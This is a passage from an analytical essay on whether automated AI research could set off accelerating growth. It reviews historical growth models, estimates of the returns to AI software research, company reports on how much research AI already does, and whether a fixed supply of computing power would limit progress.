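Charles Jones explains this steadiness with *semi-endogenous growth theory*. In this theory, growth comes from research inside the economy, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows, which ultimately depends on population growth. The theory takes population growth as given.

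The American economy has grown faster than population growth alone could support. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) attributes the difference to more education, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of people doing research. It estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American growth since 1950. The other sources can't add to growth forever. Moving from 1% to 2% of the population in research doubles research effort, but a country can double that share only a few more times before it runs out of people. If population growth were the only source left, and it contributed as much as before, 2% annual growth would fall to about 0.4%.

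Jones also describes two forces that could keep growth going. One is that more talented people could become researchers, since many people in China and India, and many women elsewhere, have not had the chance. The other is AI, which could assist or replace researchers in the longer term.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economic historians can't directly measure output in the distant past. DeLong (1998) estimated it mainly from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) used these estimates, with newer figures for the earliest populations, to describe history as three periods of steady exponential growth.

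| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and it has grown about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brought a similar speed-up, world output would double every one to two weeks.

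Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can begin. It could then start as a small sector that grows much faster than the rest. For example, if a sector started at a thousandth of a nearly stationary economy and doubled every year, it would grow as large as the rest in about ten years, but would hardly affect total growth for most of that time.

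The forecast of a few weeks depends heavily on how one combines the growth modes. In Hanson's preferred version, the change from farming to industry is very gradual, and we are still in the middle of it. A simpler version adds four exponential curves together and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It gives a doubling time for the next mode of between about three weeks and four years.

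Hanson also fitted both versions to data from before 1900 and checked their forecasts for the twentieth century. World output rose 37-fold, while the simpler version predicted a 35-fold rise and his preferred version only 22-fold. For more recent years, the preferred version's forecast has been too high. It implies growth of about 5.5% a year around 2020, halfway through the change to industry, but the world economy was growing by 3 to 4% a year before the pandemic. The timing of the next mode is even less certain. One of Hanson's methods gave 1976 or 1996, both already past, and others gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

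### Roodman's single curve

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits one accelerating curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model adds random shocks to a growth rate proportional to Y^B, where Y is world output. Growth is exponential if B is 0, and the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy if B is 1, as in Kremer's simple model. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%, and the next doubling takes 68% as long.

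The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, and their effects carry forward. When Roodman simulated history many times from 10,000 BC, output took off before 3000 BC in one run and hadn't taken off by AD 5000 in others. Starting from the actual economy of 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. That range assumes the model is right.

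The Industrial Revolution looks like more than an ordinary fluctuation around the curve, and the recent slowdown may be too. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, even given earlier growth, and surprisingly low at all four dates since 1990. To return to the curve by 2037, the world economy would have to grow by about 11% a year from 2019.

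Other fits have given dates for infinite output that have already passed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that the growth trend from 1300 to 1950 implied infinite output in the late twentieth century.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. The time new inventions take to spread is enough to rule it out, though the economy could still become enormous. In another version of the model, growth uses up natural resources faster than nature replaces them, and the boom ends in collapse. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard models assume, and thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion in growth.

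### Weak data and a one-off revolution

Both approaches depend on very poor data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that growth was accelerating steadily before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution.

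Uncertainty about the world's population in the year 1 can change whether growth appears to have sped up afterward. By Kremer's main estimates, population rose about 42-fold in the ten thousand years before the year 1, starting from 4 million people. It then rose 2.5-fold by 1500, a pace that would multiply it about 450-fold over ten thousand years, so growth seems to have sped up. Kremer's appendix also gives estimates by the demographer John Durand, who put the population at about 300 million in the year 1 and 510 million in 1500. Starting from the same 4 million, population would have risen 75-fold before the year 1. The 1.7-fold rise by 1500 is equivalent to only 34-fold over ten thousand years, so on these figures growth slowed down.

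Kremer found that growth rose with population in Durand's full data, but those data cover only six dates and include the rapid growth after 1750. When Garfinkel fitted Kremer's main data up to 1700, he couldn't rule out ordinary exponential growth.

Garfinkel also reports that Kremer's model may no longer predict acceleration if one estimates a key parameter from recent data. The values of r show how this could happen. Kremer's estimates imply an r of 2, because he compared modern technological progress with growth in the whole population. Bloom and colleagues compared it with research effort, which grew much faster, and their figures imply an r of about 0.3. That is just below the threshold for acceleration if land's share is a third, but well above it if land's share is a tenth. An r measured in modern America may also not apply to ancient farming.

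An alternative is that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change. Garfinkel argues that farming societies grew largely by clearing land, spreading crops and acquiring draught animals, while industrial societies had fossil fuels, widespread education and organised research. He gives the example of the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade made English wages unusually high and coal was unusually cheap, so inventing machines that used coal to save labour was profitable. If growth sped up because of a particular combination of circumstances like this, that acceleration gives us little reason to expect another.

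Paul Christiano replied that throwing out bad data leaves people with whatever they believed beforehand. He thinks random but continuing acceleration is a simpler starting assumption than two separate jumps. He also pointed out that growth rose over several centuries after 1500, which doesn't fit well with a single jump. Garfinkel answered that a one-off transition could take several centuries.

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman made a different objection, that episodic acceleration doesn't imply a calm future. If Hanson's next growth mode doubled output every few weeks, the one after it could arrive within days and double output in seconds, which would again point to a singularity. However, Roodman thought it quite plausible that all the episodes have already happened.

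Garfinkel seems right that we can't tell from the ancient data whether growth accelerated steadily. It is much clearer that growth is many times faster today than it was two thousand years ago, whichever estimates one uses. The record therefore gives little reason to be confident that growth will stay near its present rate, but it doesn't show when growth will change or by how much.

### If the economy can produce researchers

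The mechanism in Kremer's model is more useful for thinking about AI than the fitted curves are. If AI systems can do research and companies can produce them like other goods, more output can again fund more researchers.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI would make research effort grow much faster. Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, but the paper estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. While AI does only a small part of the research, its growth barely affects the total. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do, and its output grows tenfold a year. After one year, the total has grown by only about 9%, but after two years AI does as much research as people do, and after three years it does ten times as much.

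A threshold like Kremer's also applies if machines do research and make more machines. Growth accelerates if r is above the share of output that comes from inputs the economy can't make more of. In a farming society that input was land. After the demographic transition, human labour became such an input too, and it earns roughly 60% of income in rich countries, so an r of 0.3 is well below the threshold. If AI took over nearly all human work, the share might fall to about a tenth, from land and natural resources, and an r of 0.3 would be enough for growth to accelerate.

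The threshold is lower than in the software loop because the number of machines also grows here, while the software loop holds the stock of computers fixed. Roodman gives a simple example in which an economy produces 1 unit of output and invests enough to double both its technology and all its other inputs, which raises output to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy can then triple both, which multiplies output by nine, to 36.

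This argument assumes that each input's share of income stays constant. If people remained essential for even a few tasks, those tasks could become bottlenecks and take a growing share of income as everything else became cheap. Natural resources could do the same.

A loop of machines could also run faster than the old one, which depended on people. People need almost two decades to grow up, and rich parents chose to have fewer children. Companies can copy a trained AI system as soon as they have a computer to run it on, and they have a reason to keep doing so as long as the copies are profitable. *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (Crawford, 2025) describes the extreme case in which production no longer needs labour. In that case, growth keeps accelerating until technology reaches physical limits, after which the economy can still grow exponentially by building more machines.

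### How slowly farming and steam spread

Crawford nevertheless expects AI to take decades to transform most of the economy. Farming spread at about one kilometre a year, so it took thousands of years to cross a continent. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later.

Part of the delay came from the engine itself. Newcomen's engine moved up and down, which was fine for pumping water out of a mine but not for turning machinery. It also burned so much coal that it was worth using only where coal was cheap, and it was too heavy to put on a vehicle. Engineers needed about a century to produce working steamships and locomotives. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, which could not use engines until the internal combustion engine arrived. The railways even increased the demand for horses at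 first, because people and goods still had to get to and from the station.

Customers also had to change how they worked. Roots of Progress (2024) describes how electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories. Replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor achieved little. The big gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work. Companies may likewise have to reorganise before they get much out of AI.

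So far, AI has had little visible effect on overall growth. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, American growth has followed its earlier trend instead of accelerating as the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted. Growth exceeded 3.5% in 2004 and 2021, but the housing bubble and the pandemic recovery explain those years.

The history is good evidence that a new technology can take a long time to change the whole economy, but much weaker evidence that AI will take decades. If farming took about 3,000 years to cross Europe and steam took about 200 to replace horses, another speed-up of the same size would mean about 13 years for AI. A ratio between two rough numbers is weak evidence, but it shows that the same history is compatible with a much faster transition than Crawford expects.

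Crawford's point also applies less to AI research than to the rest of the economy. He says the transition currently moves at the speed of humans, who have to adapt AI to each new use. A feedback loop in AI software needs only a few companies to adapt AI to one use, AI research, and those companies build the systems and know them best. Farms and hospitals could take decades to reorganise without slowing that loop much, unless AI companies depended on them for money, data or equipment.

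## Returns to research in AI software

Whether a feedback loop in AI software would speed up or fade depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Most published estimates of r are above 1. However, they come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, and rough corrections for this bring many of them below 1.

### Measuring progress and effort

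Researchers separate progress in software from progress in hardware by tracking how much computing power it takes to achieve a fixed result. For example, training a program to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy at recognising images took 44 times less computing power by 2019, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months.

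Research effort is harder to measure, so for most fields *Estimating Idea Production* uses the number of people who published papers on the subject. For computer vision, it uses an estimate that efficiency doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an r of about 1.45.

| Field | Efficiency | Research effort | r by division | r from fitting the equation (90% range) |
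|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months | doubled every 13 months | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | doubled every 11 months | doubled every 18 months | 1.7 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers | doubled every 2 years | doubled every 8 years | 4.2 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | doubled every 6.3 years | doubled every 9.5 years | 1.5 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |
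| Stockfish, a chess program | grew 55% a year | grew 23% a year | 2.4 | 0.8 (about 0.6 to 1.1) |

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error, and here it counts as more efficient when the system needs less practice. SAT solvers, which engineers use to check chip designs, work out whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources, such as trucks among delivery routes.

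SAT solvers have the highest r in the table even though they improved much more slowly than computer vision. Their r is high because the number of people working on them grew only about a quarter as fast as their efficiency. This estimate of r is very uncertain. It relies on a two-year doubling time for efficiency, which combines the usual two years for Moore's law with a remark in another paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

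### Why not just divide?

Dividing the growth rates works when both have been steady for a long time. Suppose a team of fixed size makes a program 10% better in a year. Research effort has grown by 0%, so division gives an infinite r, even if the team's gains are shrinking every year.

This matters a lot for Stockfish. *Estimating Idea Production* used 255 measurements of its strength and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. The fitted r is 0.8, a third of what division gives. With that r, a 23% annual rise in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The estimate therefore implies that most of the actual 55% growth was temporary and came from easy ideas that would run out. Language models are also a young field, so division could overstate their r for the same reason.

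The other four fields each had only one overall growth figure for efficiency, too little data to fit the equation in the ordinary way. The survey instead started with a very wide range of possible values of r, about 0.03 to 38, and narrowed it to those that could plausibly have produced the observed growth. One figure can narrow the range a good deal, but it isn't enough to test whether the equation is right.

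The ranges are also valid only if the estimates behind them are right. If efficiency in computer vision had doubled every 16 months, as in the AlexNet comparison, and the growth rate of the number of authors were unchanged, division would give an r of 0.8 instead of 1.45. The two efficiency estimates cover different years and use different methods, but the choice between them moves r across the threshold of 1.

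### Adjusting for better abilities and fixed hardware

In their 2025 analysis for Forethought, Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision, which they consider the closest of these fields to leading AI systems. They then raise the estimate for two reasons.

Most of these figures cover only training. Developers also improve a trained system through *post-training*, such as further training on particular tasks, and by connecting it to tools. These gains multiply those from better training, and Eth and Davidson think including them could raise r by up to a factor of two.

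AI systems also gain abilities that no earlier system had. Efficiency figures miss this because they compare how much computing power older and newer methods need to reach the same result, and no comparison is possible if the older method couldn't reach it with any realistic amount. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* gives this as a reason why the 44-fold figure may greatly understate progress in image recognition. Eth and Davidson suggest another factor of two, though this is largely a guess.

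They also look at algorithms outside AI. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They warn that this figure is especially uncertain. Overall, their first estimate of r for AI software is between 1 and 4.

They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed. All the historical estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. This let them run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress attributed to their work in estimates of r may have come from the extra computing power. Each larger generation of computers may also have given researchers new easy ideas that work only at that scale and couldn't be tested earlier. In a software intelligence explosion, this supply of new ideas would stop.

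On the other hand, better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can sometimes predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson weighed these points and roughly halved their range. They didn't calculate the reduction, and the threshold of 1 is near the middle of the new range.

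### Estimates for language models

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) repeated the exercise for three fields and added language models. They counted papers instead of authors, partly because more productive researchers publish more. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.2, but the ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning both extend below 1, one of them to 0.38.

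Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's resources between 2022 and 2025, when its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. To combine these into one measure of research effort, they weighted each by its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI budgeted $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing accounted for 59%. A more careful count gives about 75%, and they settled on two-thirds.

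In natural logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition, computing grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. Research effort therefore grew by

(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

or about 3.2-fold a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, half the figure for language models from counting papers.

The effect of fixed hardware also follows from these weights. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research effort, doubling only the number of researchers multiplies total effort by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. This cuts the effective r to a third, so 1.9 becomes about 0.6 and 0.96 becomes about 0.3. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates then fall below 1, and a software intelligence explosion would need an original r above 3.

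The calculation assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing computing power, and to the same degree no matter how many there are. Nobody has established this, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* reaches opposite conclusions with two versions of its model. But the calculation shows that Forethought's halving isn't an especially pessimistic correction.

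### How fast would progress accelerate?

If hardware doesn't matter much, r could stay at Ho and Whitfill's original values after AI takes over all the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates what would happen in that case. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

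They average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The rate of progress then rises as A^0.39, where A is software efficiency and the exponent is λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. For progress to become ten times as fast, efficiency has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine.

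They take the length of the first doubling, 4.5 months, from an estimate of recent software progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The nine doublings together take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then AI software would be about 500 times more efficient, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The least reliable number here is probably the estimate of λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but progress should less than double, because researchers get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and say that their data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately.

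This matters because the speed of the acceleration depends on λ as well as r. If r is still about 1.4 but λ is 1, the 17 months become about 23. If λ is 0.5, they become 44. Progress accelerates in all three cases, but companies and governments would have much more time to respond with λ at 0.5.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can match top researchers, a single company could run the equivalent of millions of them. If this workforce cut the first doubling to one month, nine doublings would take less than four months. They state that their result assumes no other bottlenecks. If r were cut to a third to account for fixed hardware, progress would not accelerate, although the first few doublings could still be quick.

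### Who counts as an AI researcher?

Counting only papers on language models misses relevant work in other fields. Ho and Whitfill point out that modern language models rely on residual connections, a way of passing information around parts of a neural network that owes much to computer vision research. Counting all vision papers would include too much, since most have nothing to do with language.

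The estimate from OpenAI's resources has a similar problem, because it leaves out academic research, and OpenAI uses ideas that academics publish. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. Ho and Whitfill add that academic ideas may matter less, since it's often unclear whether they will work on the largest systems.

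Numbers of authors also don't account for changes in average productivity. If the researchers who joined the field during the boom were less productive on average than those already in it, research effort grew more slowly than the number of authors, and the true r is higher than estimated. Better software tools could have had the opposite effect.

We can't even assume that the growth in effort caused the progress. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy cover 67 years, but research effort and productivity rose together so smoothly that *Estimating Idea Production* finds the data about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ from β. The survey couldn't rule out statistically that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity. It would be strange if research had no effect, but the result is a reason to be careful with AI estimates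 that rest on far less data. The Stockfish data, in which testing rose and fell more independently of progress, provide some evidence that effort matters.

### How fast is software improving?

Estimates of progress in language models differ even more than estimates of effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. For *pretraining*, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computing power needed for a given result fell threefold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimated 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. For the whole process, including post-training, Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year in 2025, and Ho estimated tenfold in 2026. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is equivalent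 to 6.3-fold a year.

The table divides each of these by the 3.2-fold annual growth in research effort at OpenAI. The last column applies Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed hardware.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r with growing computing power | r with fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.3 |
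| Pretraining, models from many developers | 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Whole process (2025 estimate) | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Benchmark scores | 6.3-fold | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Whole process (2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The value of r ranges from 0.35 to 2 depending only on which estimate is used. The higher figures seem more relevant, since post-training now accounts for much of what AI systems can do, but none of them reaches 1 in the last column. The tenfold estimate would reach 1 if computing power made up half of research effort instead of two-thirds, so a moderate change in one uncertain number could reverse the conclusion.

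All these figures also concern training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power each one needs. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of the fall came from better hardware, and Forethought notes that companies' profit margins fell too. If software alone had produced even a 9-fold fall, r would be about 1.9 before any correction for fixed hardware. Nobody seems to have properly estimated r from running costs.

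### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a single efficiency figure may not exist. They tried to find the sources of the total gain of about 22,000-fold that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated between 2012 and 2023.

They removed the improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements saved less than half of the computing power. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total gain of 21.7-fold over the older design, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold, because their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold. The figure they were trying to explain was nearly 300 times larger.

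They then repeated the comparison with models of different sizes. The biggest change of the period was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extended the trend to the size of leading training runs, the saving was about 77-fold for 2017 and, even with an early version of the Transformer, about 350-fold for 2023.

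A change in how developers balance model size against the amount of training text also saves more compute at larger scales. Including this change, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain by 2023. The two changes whose savings grow with scale contributed 88% of the doublings in that gain.

This affects r because the measured efficiency gain from an old idea can keep growing without new research. The Transformer saved more computing power in 2023 than in 2017 mostly because companies were training much larger models. An estimate of r counts that increase as a result of the research published in between.

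In an extreme example from Gundlach and colleagues, a hypothetical company trains a larger model every year but never changes its design, a Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each word. Measured against an LSTM, the model's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so against that baseline it doesn't improve at all. Someone using LSTMs as the baseline would therefore calculate a substantial r, even though the company had invented nothing.

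If only the gains available to small models counted as real research progress, the total gain might be about 20-fold, based on what Gundlach and colleagues suggest for the smallest scales. That is 4.3 doublings, compared with 14.4 for a 22,000-fold gain, and it would lower Ho and Whitfill's r for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6.

That correction is probably too large. A company that stops buying computers keeps the enormous ones it has, along with the full benefit of the Transformer. If its AI researchers found another idea of that kind, they could use it at large scale immediately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the related point that when progress depends on scale, better software may increase ability much more for companies with more computing power, even if each company's computing power stays fixed. With fixed hardware, old ideas would no longer become more valuable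 automatically, but new ideas could still bring large gains.

The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), thousands of times fewer than leading models had by 2023. The 350-fold figure therefore depends on a long extrapolation and is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with size. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning and longer reasoning became major sources of progress.

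*Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for this kind of scale dependence and considered it negligible. However, it fitted equations to the published results of many models, in which better methods and more computing power arrived together. Gundlach and colleagues changed one thing at a time, which separates the effects of methods and computing power much better. I expect their main finding to hold even if the exact multiples change.

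### What AI companies report

Companies have also begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI already does. Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three parts: the effect of research effort on software quality, of software quality on AI's abilities, and of those abilities on research effort. The company figures mostly describe the third effect, while r describes the first.

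In statements quoted by Chan and colleagues, OpenAI says that its staff use AI in practically every part of the company and that its agents help to train and evaluate future models. Google says that its staff use AI in almost all coding, technical design and search for research ideas, though to varying degrees.

Wide use doesn't show how much research effort AI adds. A company could report wide use whether AI tidies up everyone's code or designs most of the experiments.

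In work published by Anthropic, Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By Amdahl's law, if this work took no time and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic's research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. AI systems were already writing over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May, so the share of code that AI writes greatly overstates how much of the research it can do alone.

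A company's pace of progress would also be hard to interpret. Suppose progress stayed steady while AI took on more of the research. AI might have added a lot of research effort that diminishing returns offset, which would suggest a low r. Or it might have added very little effort so far, in which case the steady pace would be no evidence about r.

AI systems already beat human experts at some parts of research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI working without help found better solutions to an AI safety problem, and others in which it better predicted which research ideas would work or which next steps were worth taking. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than conferences. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers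 can complete in hours or days.

Better judgement about ideas bears on the correction for fixed hardware, though none of these results measures r. If AI chose experiments so well that researchers learned twice as much from each one, the effect would be similar to doubling the number of computers for experiments. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for computing power, that would raise research effort by about 59%. If better AI keeps making experiments more productive, cutting r to a third is too severe, because the useful amount of computing power would grow even with fixed hardware.

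Cunningham and colleagues combine the three parts of the loop in a rough calculation. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores from many tests. They estimate that progress would accelerate without more people or computers only if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

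The 15% threshold depends on r. If r were twice the assumed value, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and AI would already have passed it. Estimates of r for language models vary by more than a factor of two, so the gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring.

The calculation concerns the present, when people still do much of the research. The simple threshold of r = 1 applies only after AI takes over all of it. Chan and colleagues estimate when that might happen by extrapolating from tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Since 2024, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, has doubled about every three months. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that would take an expert several months. Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative, and r may have changed by then.

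A better estimate of r would need yearly figures from inside the companies for software efficiency and every major input to research. One input is the computing power that companies use to run AI researchers rather than experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. If it has grown faster than the other inputs, an estimate for 2026 that counted only staff and experiments would understate the growth in research effort and overstate r.

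## Inputs that could hold back AI research: computing power, human tasks and time

Progress may not accelerate even if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, because research takes more than labour from AI. It also takes computing power for experiments, people for whatever AI can't yet do, and time. If one of these stays fixed and nothing can replace it, each further doubling of AI labour adds less research.

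AI labour could grow enormously without giving a company any more chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Its computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a single word), and AI systems that spent up to eight hours on research tasks used about half a million tokens each. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's, and it leaves no computing power for customers.

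### When labour can replace computing power

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the elasticity is 2, a laboratory minimizing its costs will use 2% more computing power per researcher. If it is 0.5, the laboratory will use only 0.5% more, because extra computing power is of little use without more researchers.

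Economists often combine computing power K and labour L into research effort R with the formula

R = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity and the two halves give both inputs equal weight. Suppose K and L both start at 1, so R is 1 as well, and then labour grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. At σ = 2, R becomes (½ + ½ × √100)², or about 30. At σ = 0.5, it becomes 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100), or 1.98.

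| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour is below 1, fixed computing power limits research effort, however much labour there is. At an elasticity of 0.9, research effort could still grow 512-fold before reaching that limit, which is enough for a dramatic burst of progress.

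*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows how the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, the familiar condition applies and r must exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed hardware assumed this case, which is why a labour share of one third gave a threshold of 3. If the elasticity is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

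### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff. They had 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, and wages from financial statements or, where there were none, from job advertisements and salary websites. They measured the price of computing by the cost of renting the chips each company probably had.

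In the baseline analysis, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 2.58. When the price of computing fell by half relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. At that elasticity, the two would be good substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not stop an explosion.

The baseline treats a unit of computing power as equally useful whatever the size of the leading models. But researchers may learn little about a model from an experiment on one a thousandth of its size. So Whitfill and Wu also tried counting experiments at the scale of the latest models instead of units of computing power. By that count, research was getting more expensive. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper while models become 1,000 times larger, for example, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. The companies still spent a growing share of their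 money on computing, as if they could not make do with fewer experiments. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate record of how much computing power went into experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used to train its models, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The baseline therefore mostly measures how fast models grew. Companies built larger models partly because they had discovered that larger models worked better, and a comparison with prices can make this look like substitution. In the second analysis, the assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments the same for every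 company in every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive, cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development computing power going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming a constant ratio of experiments to training of nine to one, instead of one to three, would not affect the elasticities, because a constant factor drops out of the calculation. They would be different if the ratio had changed over the decade, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

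Calculating the price of computing differently also lowers the baseline elasticity from above 1 to 0.89. At values below 1, a fixed stock of chips does impose a ceiling. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. The estimate for full-scale experiments stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

The dispute is therefore mainly about whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. The Transformer's advantage over older designs is much larger at large scale, which suggests that they sometimes do. But researchers can already predict some results from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate makes no difference to whether an explosion is possible. If researchers can always learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many, but that number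 still can't grow. An explosion would require researchers to keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient training methods don't remove the limit either, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for the leading models by the same proportion.

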